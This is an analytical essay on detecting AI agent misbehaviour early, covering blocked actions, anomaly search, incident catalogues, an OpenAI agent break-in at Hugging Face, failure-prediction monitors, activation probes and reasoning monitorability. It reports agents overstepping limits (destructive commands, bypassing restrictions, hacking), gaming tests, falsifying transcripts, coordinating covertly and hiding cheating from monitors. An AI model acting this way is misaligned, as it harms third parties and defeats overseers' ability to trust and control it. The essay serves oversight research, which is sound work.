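- During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
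- A user wanted read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

The second case could have done a lot of damage, but a correction rate would not include it because nobody had to correct anything. Blocked actions are useful as an indicator mainly because they capture such cases. The computer logs them automatically, and they can show how severe an agent's mistakes would have been without the barrier.

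The number of denials is harder to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one denial. False alarms could produce that figure, though Anthropic may be right to take it as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work" without slowing legitimate tasks. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial, and a session with 100 has a 33% chance. Gusto would have to read a sample of its denials to find out how many stopped something harmful.

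Changes to the classifier also affect the count. In Apollo Research's tests with synthetic attacks, Anthropic's improvements cut the share of attacks that the classifier missed from 12% to 7%, so the same attempts would now produce about 6% more blocks. Anthropic has also added rules about data sharing and destructive commands, which can create new denials. To keep the series comparable, a company could run the old classifier alongside the new one for a few weeks, or replay a fixed set of old sessions through both.

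Auto mode already has an action threshold. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Acting on repeated blocks is sensible, but handing the most troublesome sessions to the user is odd, because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. A user who has just seen three blocks may be more careful than those testers were. Anthropic could check this by comparing how often users refuse prompts before and after the switch.

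An agent's behavior after a block may be more informative than the block itself. In Anthropic's three cases, the agent found a safer approach or asked the user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that did neither. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. Restrictions prevented the submission, and the agent spent an hour getting past them, where earlier models had given up. After several incidents during limited internal use, OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows the whole run, and later restored access.

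OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One action they missed was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out. A process safety engineer would call this a near miss and grade it by the harm it could have done. If companies grade such events by actual damage, their counts of severe events will leave out those that were harmless by luck, which are as good a warning as the others.

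### Behavior that nobody has named yet

A rubric, a monitor and a blocking rule all depend on somebody having described the behavior in advance. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, offer a way to look for behavior that nobody has described. Their software compares groups of agent runs and points a person to whatever one group does unusually often:

1. It splits each run into individual actions, such as running one command.
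2. A language model summarizes each action in general terms, so that searching for a function in two different projects gets a similar summary.
3. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the software places it on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. For each point on the map, the software calculates how densely one group's actions cluster there, and subtracts the average density for the other groups.
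5. A person reads examples from the areas with the largest differences and decides whether anything is wrong.

The software found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a project and asks agents to rewrite it. The original code was still in the project's saved history. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of actions that read this history, and it was copying the answers. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks. A drop of 12.5 points would then be only two tasks, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

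A conventional monitor might have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the same trick on another benchmark, it described the action as "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they told it what to look for.

They also measured how many actions a reviewer has to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehavior:

| Benchmark | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
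|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with one model that could see future fixes | 3 | 29 |

These are large reductions, but the misbehavior was fairly common. In the SWE-bench data, reading the history made up 2% of the model's actions. A database deletion that happened once in a million actions would be a single point on the map. The method also needs a group that behaves differently, so it will not find something that every agent does.

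A company with deployed agents would naturally compare this week's sessions with last month's, or a new model with the old one on the same kind of work. That would give an early sign that something has changed, but not whether the change is bad. Zhong and colleagues deliberately leave that judgment to people, so the tool has no false alarm rate. To estimate one, a company would have to record how many highlighted clusters turned out to be harmless. The more than 63,000 actions used in the tests all came from benchmarks, and real work varies much more from week to week.

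*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) searches for unknown failures differently, starting from how users respond. This can uncover failures that no rubric covers, but only after a user has reacted to them.

### Published incidents

Individual incidents can reveal details that a count leaves out, such as what an agent did first. METR grades the 44 cases in its collection on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and one for how much it deceived people. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from small departures to resisting an active investigation or an attempted shutdown. Twenty-five of the cases involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

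Like API's tiers, this scheme gives different companies a common way to describe severity. The number of cases says little about how often they happen, though:

- 18 come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting.
- 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on three models.
- Three come from an OpenAI blog post.
- Two come from companies that shared them anonymously.

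Anthropic accounts for almost half of the collection because it published detailed reports. A company that published nothing would not appear, so using the list to rank companies would penalize disclosure.

Such lists can leave out large incidents, as OpenAI's record shows. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The posts were a clear signal, since almost any alarm on the wiki's edit count would have gone off within the first few dozen, but the site was dormant and the count could only help someone who was monitoring it.

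OpenAI then said that standards for sharing such incidents were overdue, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing them, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The framework covers, among other things, new ways for models to act without authorization or to coordinate with other models (AsiaOne, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behaviour, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

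Six reports in six months should not serve as a baseline, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish. The framework also emphasizes new kinds of behavior, which suits learning better than counting. A list of new behaviors could leave out a known kind of misbehavior that agents repeat a thousand times, which may be the more important warning. Refining companies' rates became comparable only after API set a threshold for each type of event, and nothing similar exists for agents.

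### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were in an internal test, with the safeguards that protect ordinary users switched off, so this was not strictly a deployment incident. It is still the best-documented case of a serious incident that followed warning signs.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and from each other, but they shared a store of software packages called Artifactory. The main participant was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and are in universal time.

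| Date (2026) | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package store, the first known case | No report of anyone noticing |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file | No report of anyone noticing |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package store | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time |
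| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the store | No report of anyone noticing |
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning of the internal network | Responders link it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity takes the store offline | Responders find the administrator-level break-in and shut the store down |
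| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after closing the known holes | n/a |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | No report of anyone noticing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent system | The public |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
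| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

People at OpenAI therefore had three chances to act, about 46, 14 and six days before the break-in. Each left ample time to respond, and somebody investigated on the last two occasions. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The alert on 27 June is the most instructive. Responders had already worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board, so detection had succeeded. Network scanning would be alarming in an accounting department, but it may have looked normal in a test that asks agents to hack software, where it has a high false alarm rate. Messages between agents in separate runs were a much better signal than the scanning, because those agents were supposed to have no contact at all.

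The outage in July brought a stronger response. OpenAI removed the shared password, fixed the known vulnerabilities and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand how important the messages were. The company did not ask why its agents kept attacking the system, and the agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

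Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security signals, and the correlation between them revealed the break-in. OpenAI (2026) said publicly on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true in a narrow sense. The alert on 19 July came from later activity inside OpenAI that played no part in the attack, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face. Without that further misbehavior, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

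On 20 July, the same day OpenAI made the connection, it published its account of the long-running model and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That statement concerned a monitored deployment. The attack came from tests that the new safeguards did not cover, and a record without serious incidents is reassuring only about the activity being monitored.

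### How visible the activity was

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view of the days around the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, but relied heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI could redact the published text.

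OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages.

There should have been no messages at all, so this indicator needed no statistics. The first post on a board after the July repairs came about 60 hours before the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. Even an alarm set at a thousand messages would have gone off more than two days before the extraction. Process plants have similar measurements, such as flow through a line that should be closed, which are attractive because a single reading can justify action.

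The agents' reasoning also contained warnings. METR found that the agents recognized the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads this reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders should pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so a day's warning would be enough time to pause it before the break-in.

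That estimate is plausible but generous. OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behavior after learning what had happened, and the estimate does not account for how often the same monitor would interrupt harmless runs. Responders who receive many false alarms may start to treat every alarm the way the on-call staff treated the one in June. OpenAI could measure the false alarm rate by running the monitor on tests from earlier months and counting the alerts.

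METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Even a small rate of falsified entries is a reason to base some indicators on records that the agent cannot write, such as network traffic.

### Did any count rise beforehand?

OpenAI's investigators reviewed the training of the research model behind the attack. They found that during one training run, the model probed infrastructure outside its task more and more often, and serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, so a company that tracked only the total would have missed the rise in serious forms.

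This is the clearest case in these records of a count rising before a serious incident. It also has a believable mechanism: training rewarded agents when they succeeded by going outside their task, and this made the behavior more likely.

However, this evidence comes from one model, and the investigators knew what they were looking for. They do not compare it with training runs that led to no incident. If probing rises in most runs that train persistent models, a rise would not have distinguished this one. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs for the investigation, so it may be able to make that comparison.

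Two conditions that OpenAI could have known before the test began were also associated with trouble. One was how long an agent could work, because agents with more room to reason joined the message board more often. The other was whether the task had a solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

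(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

That ratio is impressive, but treating an unsolved task as a warning sign would still produce many false alarms. If 20,000 agents had been spread evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, almost three-quarters of it would never have joined.

The pattern appears in smaller cases too. The agent that wrote the first note on the package store was missing a file. Anthropic's agent tried to publish a report after an upload failed, and the agent that invented sixteen answers had a faulty question tool. Being unable to finish a task in the intended way may be a useful precursor, and software can detect many of these situations from error messages. But these are only the cases that somebody chose to write up. Agents constantly run into missing files and failed uploads, and nobody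 has published how often they report the problem and stop.

Nobody has tested the other counts against later incidents. Transluce published one rate for each collection of sessions, and Gusto's figure covers a single period. A company would need to follow the same teams or models over time to find out whether such counts predict incidents.

The largest companies probably have enough data for a first test. Suppose OpenAI wanted to know whether moderate alerts, which occur once per 20,000 runs, are twice as common after an earlier signal, such as a blocked action, as without one. It would need about 700,000 runs in each of two equal groups, out of tens of millions. It would have to exclude alerts that staff caused on purpose and check that the signal came before the alert and was not part of the same event. It could not run this test for the highest severity level, because the monitor had recorded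 no real cases at that level by March.

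## Prediction experiments: warnings from unfinished runs and from inside the model

Researchers can run an AI agent thousands of times on a benchmark, record a signal before each run ends, and score every run automatically, including those that go well. Several groups published such experiments in 2026. Most of the groups trained monitors to estimate from an unfinished run the chance that it would fail, and a few looked for warning signs inside the model.

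### Learning risk from final results

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, used about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks. The agents browsed websites in WebArena, served simulated customers in τ²-Bench, did varied tasks in SkillsBench and worked from the command line in TerminalBench. The only label on each run was whether it had succeeded. The monitor works like this:

1. Software converts each step into a record with fixed fields, such as the tool, its arguments, the result and the status.
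2. The monitor sorts the record into one of 16 or 32 event types, which it learns during training.
3. A small neural network keeps a running summary of the events so far and updates a risk score after each step.
4. The researchers choose a horizon for training. With a horizon of three, a step counts as risky if the run fails within three more steps. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run counts as risky.
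5. They set the alarm threshold on separate successful runs, aiming for a false alarm rate of 10%.

The table shows the results on test runs. Average precision measures how well the scores rank risky steps above safe ones, and the number in brackets is what guessing would achieve. Lead time is the average share of a failed run remaining when the alarm went off, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Average precision | Failed runs caught | False alarm rate | Lead time |
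|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 0.84 (0.30) | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 0.95 (0.80) | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 steps | 0.70 (0.09) | over 99% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | Unlimited | 0.86 (0.43) | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 0.59 (0.09) | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 0.97 (0.77) | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 0.56 (0.07) | 96% | 10% | 22% |
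| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 0.96 (0.76) | 88% | 11% | 62% |

The number of steps of warning depends heavily on the length of the run. WebArena runs average about nine steps, so a lead of 4% is less than half a step, and only an automatic block could act on it in time. TerminalBench runs average 37 steps, so a lead of 62% is roughly 23 steps. The older methods that Huang and colleagues tested also caught many failures, but mostly just before the end of the run.

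These are good results, but every task in the test runs also appeared in the training runs. TerminalBench has only 89 tasks, with almost 400 recorded runs for each. When the unlimited version caught a TerminalBench failure, it raised the alarm about 29% of the way through the run on average. By then the monitor may have detected a run going wrong, or it may just have recognized a task that agents usually fail. Huang and colleagues did not test the monitor on new tasks or new agents.

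### Finding the decisive error

With an unlimited horizon, even the sensible opening steps of a failed run count as risky. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to label the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

The researchers collected about 2,300 runs in which several agents worked together on math, coding or research tasks. They created some of the failures by inserting a mistake into a successful run and letting the agents continue, keeping the result only if the run then failed. Other runs had failed on their own. For those, a language model proposed candidates for the decisive error, and a majority of further checks had to confirm that the candidate was a real mistake and the earliest decisive one.

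The researchers then trained a fairly small model on pairs of unfinished runs that were identical except that the longer one had an extra turn containing the error. The correct answer was "continue" for the shorter run and "alarm" for the longer one. In a further round, they rewarded the model for naming the right step and the right agent.

| Measure | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
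| Combined score for finding the exact step (out of 100) | 66.4 | 46.6 |
| Failed runs where it named the exact step | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Average distance from the true step, when it raised an alarm | 0.6 steps | 1.8 steps |
| False alarm rate | 2.4% | 43.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best general-purpose model in the comparison. It found the exact step almost as often as AgentForesight, so the largest difference is in false alarms. If half of the roughly 345 test runs were safe, a rate of 2.4% would mean about four false alarms.

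The false-alarm rate may be higher in ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from its goal, reasonably wanting to avoid teaching the model that such turns are fine. But real agents often make a mistake and recover, and these are the successful runs most likely to set off a false alarm.

AgentForesight also did best on Who&When, an outside collection of failed runs, where it named the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These percentages fit 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 43, so the two models were apparently scored on different numbers of runs. If each score covers only the runs where that model raised an alarm, AgentForesight found about as many errors as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but raised no alarm on more of the failed runs. The collection contains no successful runs, so it can't provide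 a false alarm rate.

An alarm of this type goes off after the agent's mistake but before the failed result. It can stop other agents from building on a wrong answer, but it comes too late if the mistake is deleting a database.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used similar labels for 2,183 runs by web agents. A run counted as failing only from the first serious error that the agent never corrected. The paper's monitor used visible behavior such as loops, repeated actions and error messages, and it also asked the agent to make the same decision several times to see if its answers agreed.

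AUROC measures a monitor's accuracy as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen risky case higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Across five models and two benchmarks, the combined signals scored between 0.65 and 0.85, about as well as methods that need the model's internal probabilities. The signals don't need those probabilities, so they are useful for companies that rent a model and can't look inside it.

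### Seeing a quarter of the run

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a run, using 376 coding runs from SWE-Gym and 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench. It treated an AUROC of 0.70 as the minimum for a useful warning.

On the coding runs, several monitors passed that mark. Failed runs in this collection tend to be shorter, and with only a quarter of the run, size alone scored about 0.79 once the researchers let its effect follow a curve. Adding the dependencies between steps to that version made no clear difference at 25%, 50% or 75% of the run. Without the curve, the dependencies seemed to add a lot. With a quarter of the run, a monitor that used size, event counts and dependencies scored 0.74, while one that used only size and counts scored 0.63.

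The score for size also depends on hindsight. If we know we have seen exactly a quarter of a run, we can multiply the length so far by four to work out when it will end. A monitor watching a live agent can't do this. Zhao and colleagues caution that a good result at 25% is not the same as an alarm at a particular time.

On the customer-service runs, no monitor reached 0.70 at any point. Even with the complete run, the best score was 0.665, so having to decide early was not the only problem. The early-warning results are rankings, without a false alarm rate. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues planted faults in runs. With false alarms allowed on 5% of cases, the monitors caught only 6% to 12% of the faults. The researchers do not count this result as evidence because the planted faults failed the researchers' quality checks.

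### Hard tasks or bad runs?

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues raise the main objection to all this work in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (October 2026). They argue that a monitor can get an excellent score by recognizing hard tasks, without detecting anything specific to the run it is monitoring.

Their example has two coding tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. Suppose a "monitor" ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs to rank:

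- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the ranking is right.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score. Each of these ties counts as half.
- In one pair, the failure comes from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so the ranking is wrong.

The AUROC is (81 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.90, even though the monitor cannot tell which attempt at either task will fail. The problem is worse in large datasets because almost all pairs come from different tasks. The share was more than 99.9% in the two collections with a single agent where the researchers calculated it.

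The remedy is to compare only successes and failures of the same model on the same task. The researchers did this for 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, using a monitor that read the agent's visible behavior:

| What the monitor used | AUROC, all tasks mixed | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
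| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

After five turns, the monitor was 0.186 better than guessing on the mixed runs but only 0.043 better on runs of the same task, so about a quarter of its apparent skill remained. After 20 turns, about three-fifths remained, but more than half of the runs had already ended.

In a second collection of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the same-task score stayed at about 0.50 through 20 turns, which is no better than chance, while the mixed score was about 0.67. EarlyEval, a published monitor, scored up to 0.72 on these runs before the agent had done anything. Its same-task score was about 0.50 after one step and less than 0.58 at the end of the run.

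Failures also seem harder to predict in better agents. Across 17 models in a third collection, the same-task score was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, but if this pattern holds, a monitor that works today may become less useful as agents improve.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also measured the hindsight problem that affects CatchBench. One monitor scored 0.63 when they cut each run at 25% of its final length, but 0.57 when they cut it after a fixed number of turns.

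They did not test PrefixGuard or AgentForesight. PrefixGuard looks vulnerable because it trained and tested on the same tasks. Its data include enough repeated runs to check this. AgentForesight is less exposed because many of its failed runs are altered copies of safe ones and so involve the same task, but its artificial mistakes could be easier to spot than natural ones.

A monitor that only recognizes hard tasks can still be useful. In one simulation with a fixed computing budget, an agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by expected difficulty and 53 when it took them in turn. Stopping runs early would have helped only if the monitor's same-task score had reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold is for saving computing costs, and a company trying to prevent serious harm could reasonably accept stopping more good runs. But it would need to know whether an alarm means that the run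 has gone wrong or that a person should handle that sort of task.

### Failure is not misbehavior

Most of these monitors predict whether an agent will complete its task, which is different from predicting misbehavior because an agent can fail honestly or succeed by breaking the rules.

Huang and colleagues counted how often rule violations coincided with task failure, which few studies have done. They checked 359 runs in which agents handled retail orders against five rules, such as sending refunds only to a permitted account. Agents broke at least one rule in a larger share of failed runs (19 of 94, or 20%) than successful ones (21 of 265, or 8%), but more than half of the runs with a violation succeeded. In five of the 21 successful runs with violations, the shop's software had not rejected any of the agent's actions. The researchers chose the rules after looking at failed runs, so they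 may have missed violations typical of successful ones.

Predicting failure differs most from predicting misbehavior when an agent cheats. On ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict each other, so no honest solution can pass. An agent that edits the tests passes, while one that reports the contradiction fails. A monitor that predicted failure perfectly would flag every honest run and none of the cheating ones. Training a monitor on final results is therefore especially risky where agents can game the score, and a company worried about misbehavior needs training data labeled for misbehavior.

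### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer of the model, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, that the model uses to compute the next layer. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something from those numbers. To build one that predicts failure:

1. Collect runs whose outcome is known.
2. Cut each run at a chosen point, feed the text so far through the model, and record the activations at one layer.
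3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for runs that failed and low for runs that succeeded.
4. Test the weights on tasks that were not used to choose them.
5. On a new run, calculate the sum as the agent works and treat a high value as a warning.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this with two open models, using 2,048 numbers per token and cutting the runs after one, three, five and ten turns. On the same task, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to guessing. The researchers could, however, use the activations to identify almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on and to estimate the length of the run so far. A probe can therefore look accurate because it detects the project or the run's length.

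The data could reveal only a same-task score of about 0.55 or more, so a weaker signal may exist. The probes were used early in the run to predict whether it would eventually fail. Cheating that is about to happen may be easier to detect, particularly if it follows a series of failed attempts.

### A measure that rose before cheating

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, tested this idea without training on any examples of cheating. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or growing tomatoes, in which the work went either well or badly. They averaged the model's activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They call the model's position along this direction "task badness".

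As a check, researchers told a model how many times its fix had failed the tests and how many seconds the test run had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures, leveling off at about ten, but did not rise with the number of seconds.

They then measured task badness in runs of Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, comparing 48 runs in which the model cheated with 48 in which it did not. Over the ten turns before the cheat, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activations. In the runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the comparable turns. The two groups separated about five turns before the cheat, which might leave a person enough time to step in.

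The rise within a run distinguished cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77. The absolute level was much less useful. 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which cheating typically happened, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off in most of them.

Even 0.77 may be too high an estimate for live use. The researchers knew when each cheat occurred and measured the rise just before it. For honest runs, they used the turn when cheating typically happened. A live monitor would have to check for a rise at every turn, so it would have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

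The pattern also varied between models:

| Model | What happened to task badness |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench, then fell sharply afterward. It also rose in a second test, but that test had only five cheating runs |
| Gemma-4-31B | Rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench, with a smaller difference between groups. In a second test, the groups differed only at the moment of cheating |
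| GPT-OSS-20B | Was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat |

The runs for each model came from only one or two tasks in each test. This limits the problem of task difficulty, but also means the result may not apply to other work.

To test whether the state contributes to cheating, the researchers changed it artificially while the model worked. On a task where Qwen normally cheated 97% of the time, a moderate reduction in task badness cut this to 39%. On another task, increasing it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The artificial changes were about ten times larger than the natural rise, so that rise probably explains only part of the cheating.

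Reducing task badness also lowered cheating in GPT-OSS from 18.7% to 4.0%, although task badness did not predict cheating in that model. A state can contribute to misbehavior and still be a poor warning sign, because the model may also be in that state during many honest runs.

The strongest reduction stopped Qwen from cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs Qwen repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. This resembles the trouble with using injury rates as targets, because the cheating rate fell while the problem it was supposed to reveal became harder to see.

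The experiment supports a pattern in the published incidents, where agents often misbehaved after failing to finish a task in the intended way. A log of failed attempts might provide much of the same warning without access to the model's activations. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues showed that their measure responds to failures, but it would be more useful to know whether it predicts cheating better than a count of failures does.

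### Other internal signals

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built on two earlier lines of research. Work on persona vectors in 2025 found directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. In April 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that models also represent emotion concepts, and that increasing the representation of desperation made a model cheat more. In the Qwen experiment, reducing desperation lowered cheating from 97% to 64%, a smaller drop than reducing task badness produced. The model's representations of guilt and shame also rose before a cheat, while calm fell, though none of these findings requires the model to feel anything.

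Activations can also provide a warning while the model is still writing, before a program that checks finished answers could. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations often reveal cheating even when the text still looks harmless or ambiguous. The lead time is short, so the signal is most useful for blocking automatically or deciding which answers need a closer check.

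### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This is the easiest internal signal to interpret, because a person or another model can read it. The invented answers in the planning session and the attack on Hugging Face both left traces in the written reasoning. In *Breaking Bad*, GPT-OSS failed a programming problem 23 times and then wrote, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat", before doing exactly that.

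Reasoning is often less explicit about cheating. Before editing a test it had been told not to change, Qwen typically wrote that the test contained a typo. A monitor that searched for the word "cheat" would miss this, but one that compared the reasoning with the instructions could catch it. Anthropic's team also found that cheating linked to desperation can occur without any sign of emotion in the text.

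If a model is penalized during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The penalty alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs and its reasoning admits it in 18. After the penalty, it cheats in 12 and admits it in one. Detected cheating has fallen by 94%, but actual cheating has fallen by only 40%, and the number of hidden cheats has risen from two to eleven. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this risk in a 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning models. It is another case of Goodhart's law, and a good reason to monitor a model's reasoning without scoring it in training.

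### GPT-6 Astra and the decline of this signal

Written reasoning can become less informative even when nobody trains against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card also says that even monitors that read the full context, not just the reasoning, work significantly less well on Astra for responses of most lengths.

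The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked at abilities that could make Astra harder to monitor:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of math problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of cases where it kept its reasoning within an instructed limit on its form or content | 48% | 93% |

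The first row matters because a model that can do more without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the math problems in training, which would make 30.9 minutes too high. It also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style, with more unclear phrases. These are measures of ability, and the institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

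OpenAI did run such tests, mostly by instructing Astra to avoid detection. Monitors often missed what Astra did when they were shown only its reasoning. They did better when they were also shown its actions, and in one test they caught every attack on a decoy system. But Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks, and OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately doing badly on a test.

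So far, Astra does not seem able to conceal long, complicated reasoning inside innocent text. When OpenAI gave it hidden math problems that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor with full context always noticed. That inability limits what Astra could plan without leaving evidence, but a destructive command may need very little planning.

The decline also makes counts of misbehavior harder to compare between models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better alignment, and its other tests support that. But as with human reviewers, the count would also be lower if the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to measure the monitor's catch rate for each model. A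 lower catch rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference if the monitor reads actions as well as reasoning.

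## Tests before release as predictors of behavior after release

A test before release can give months of warning, compared with a few steps for a monitor that watches one run, so the developer still has time to retrain the model or hold it back. That warning is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it will with real users.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Many tests use prompts written or picked because they tend to cause trouble. These tests are good for finding out how a model fails under pressure, but they give little idea of how often it will fail in ordinary use.

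OpenAI tests unreleased models on real conversations. *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes these production evaluations. Before releasing models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the company removed the original replies from ChatGPT conversations and had the models generate new ones. Automated monitors then searched the new replies for deception and other misbehavior.

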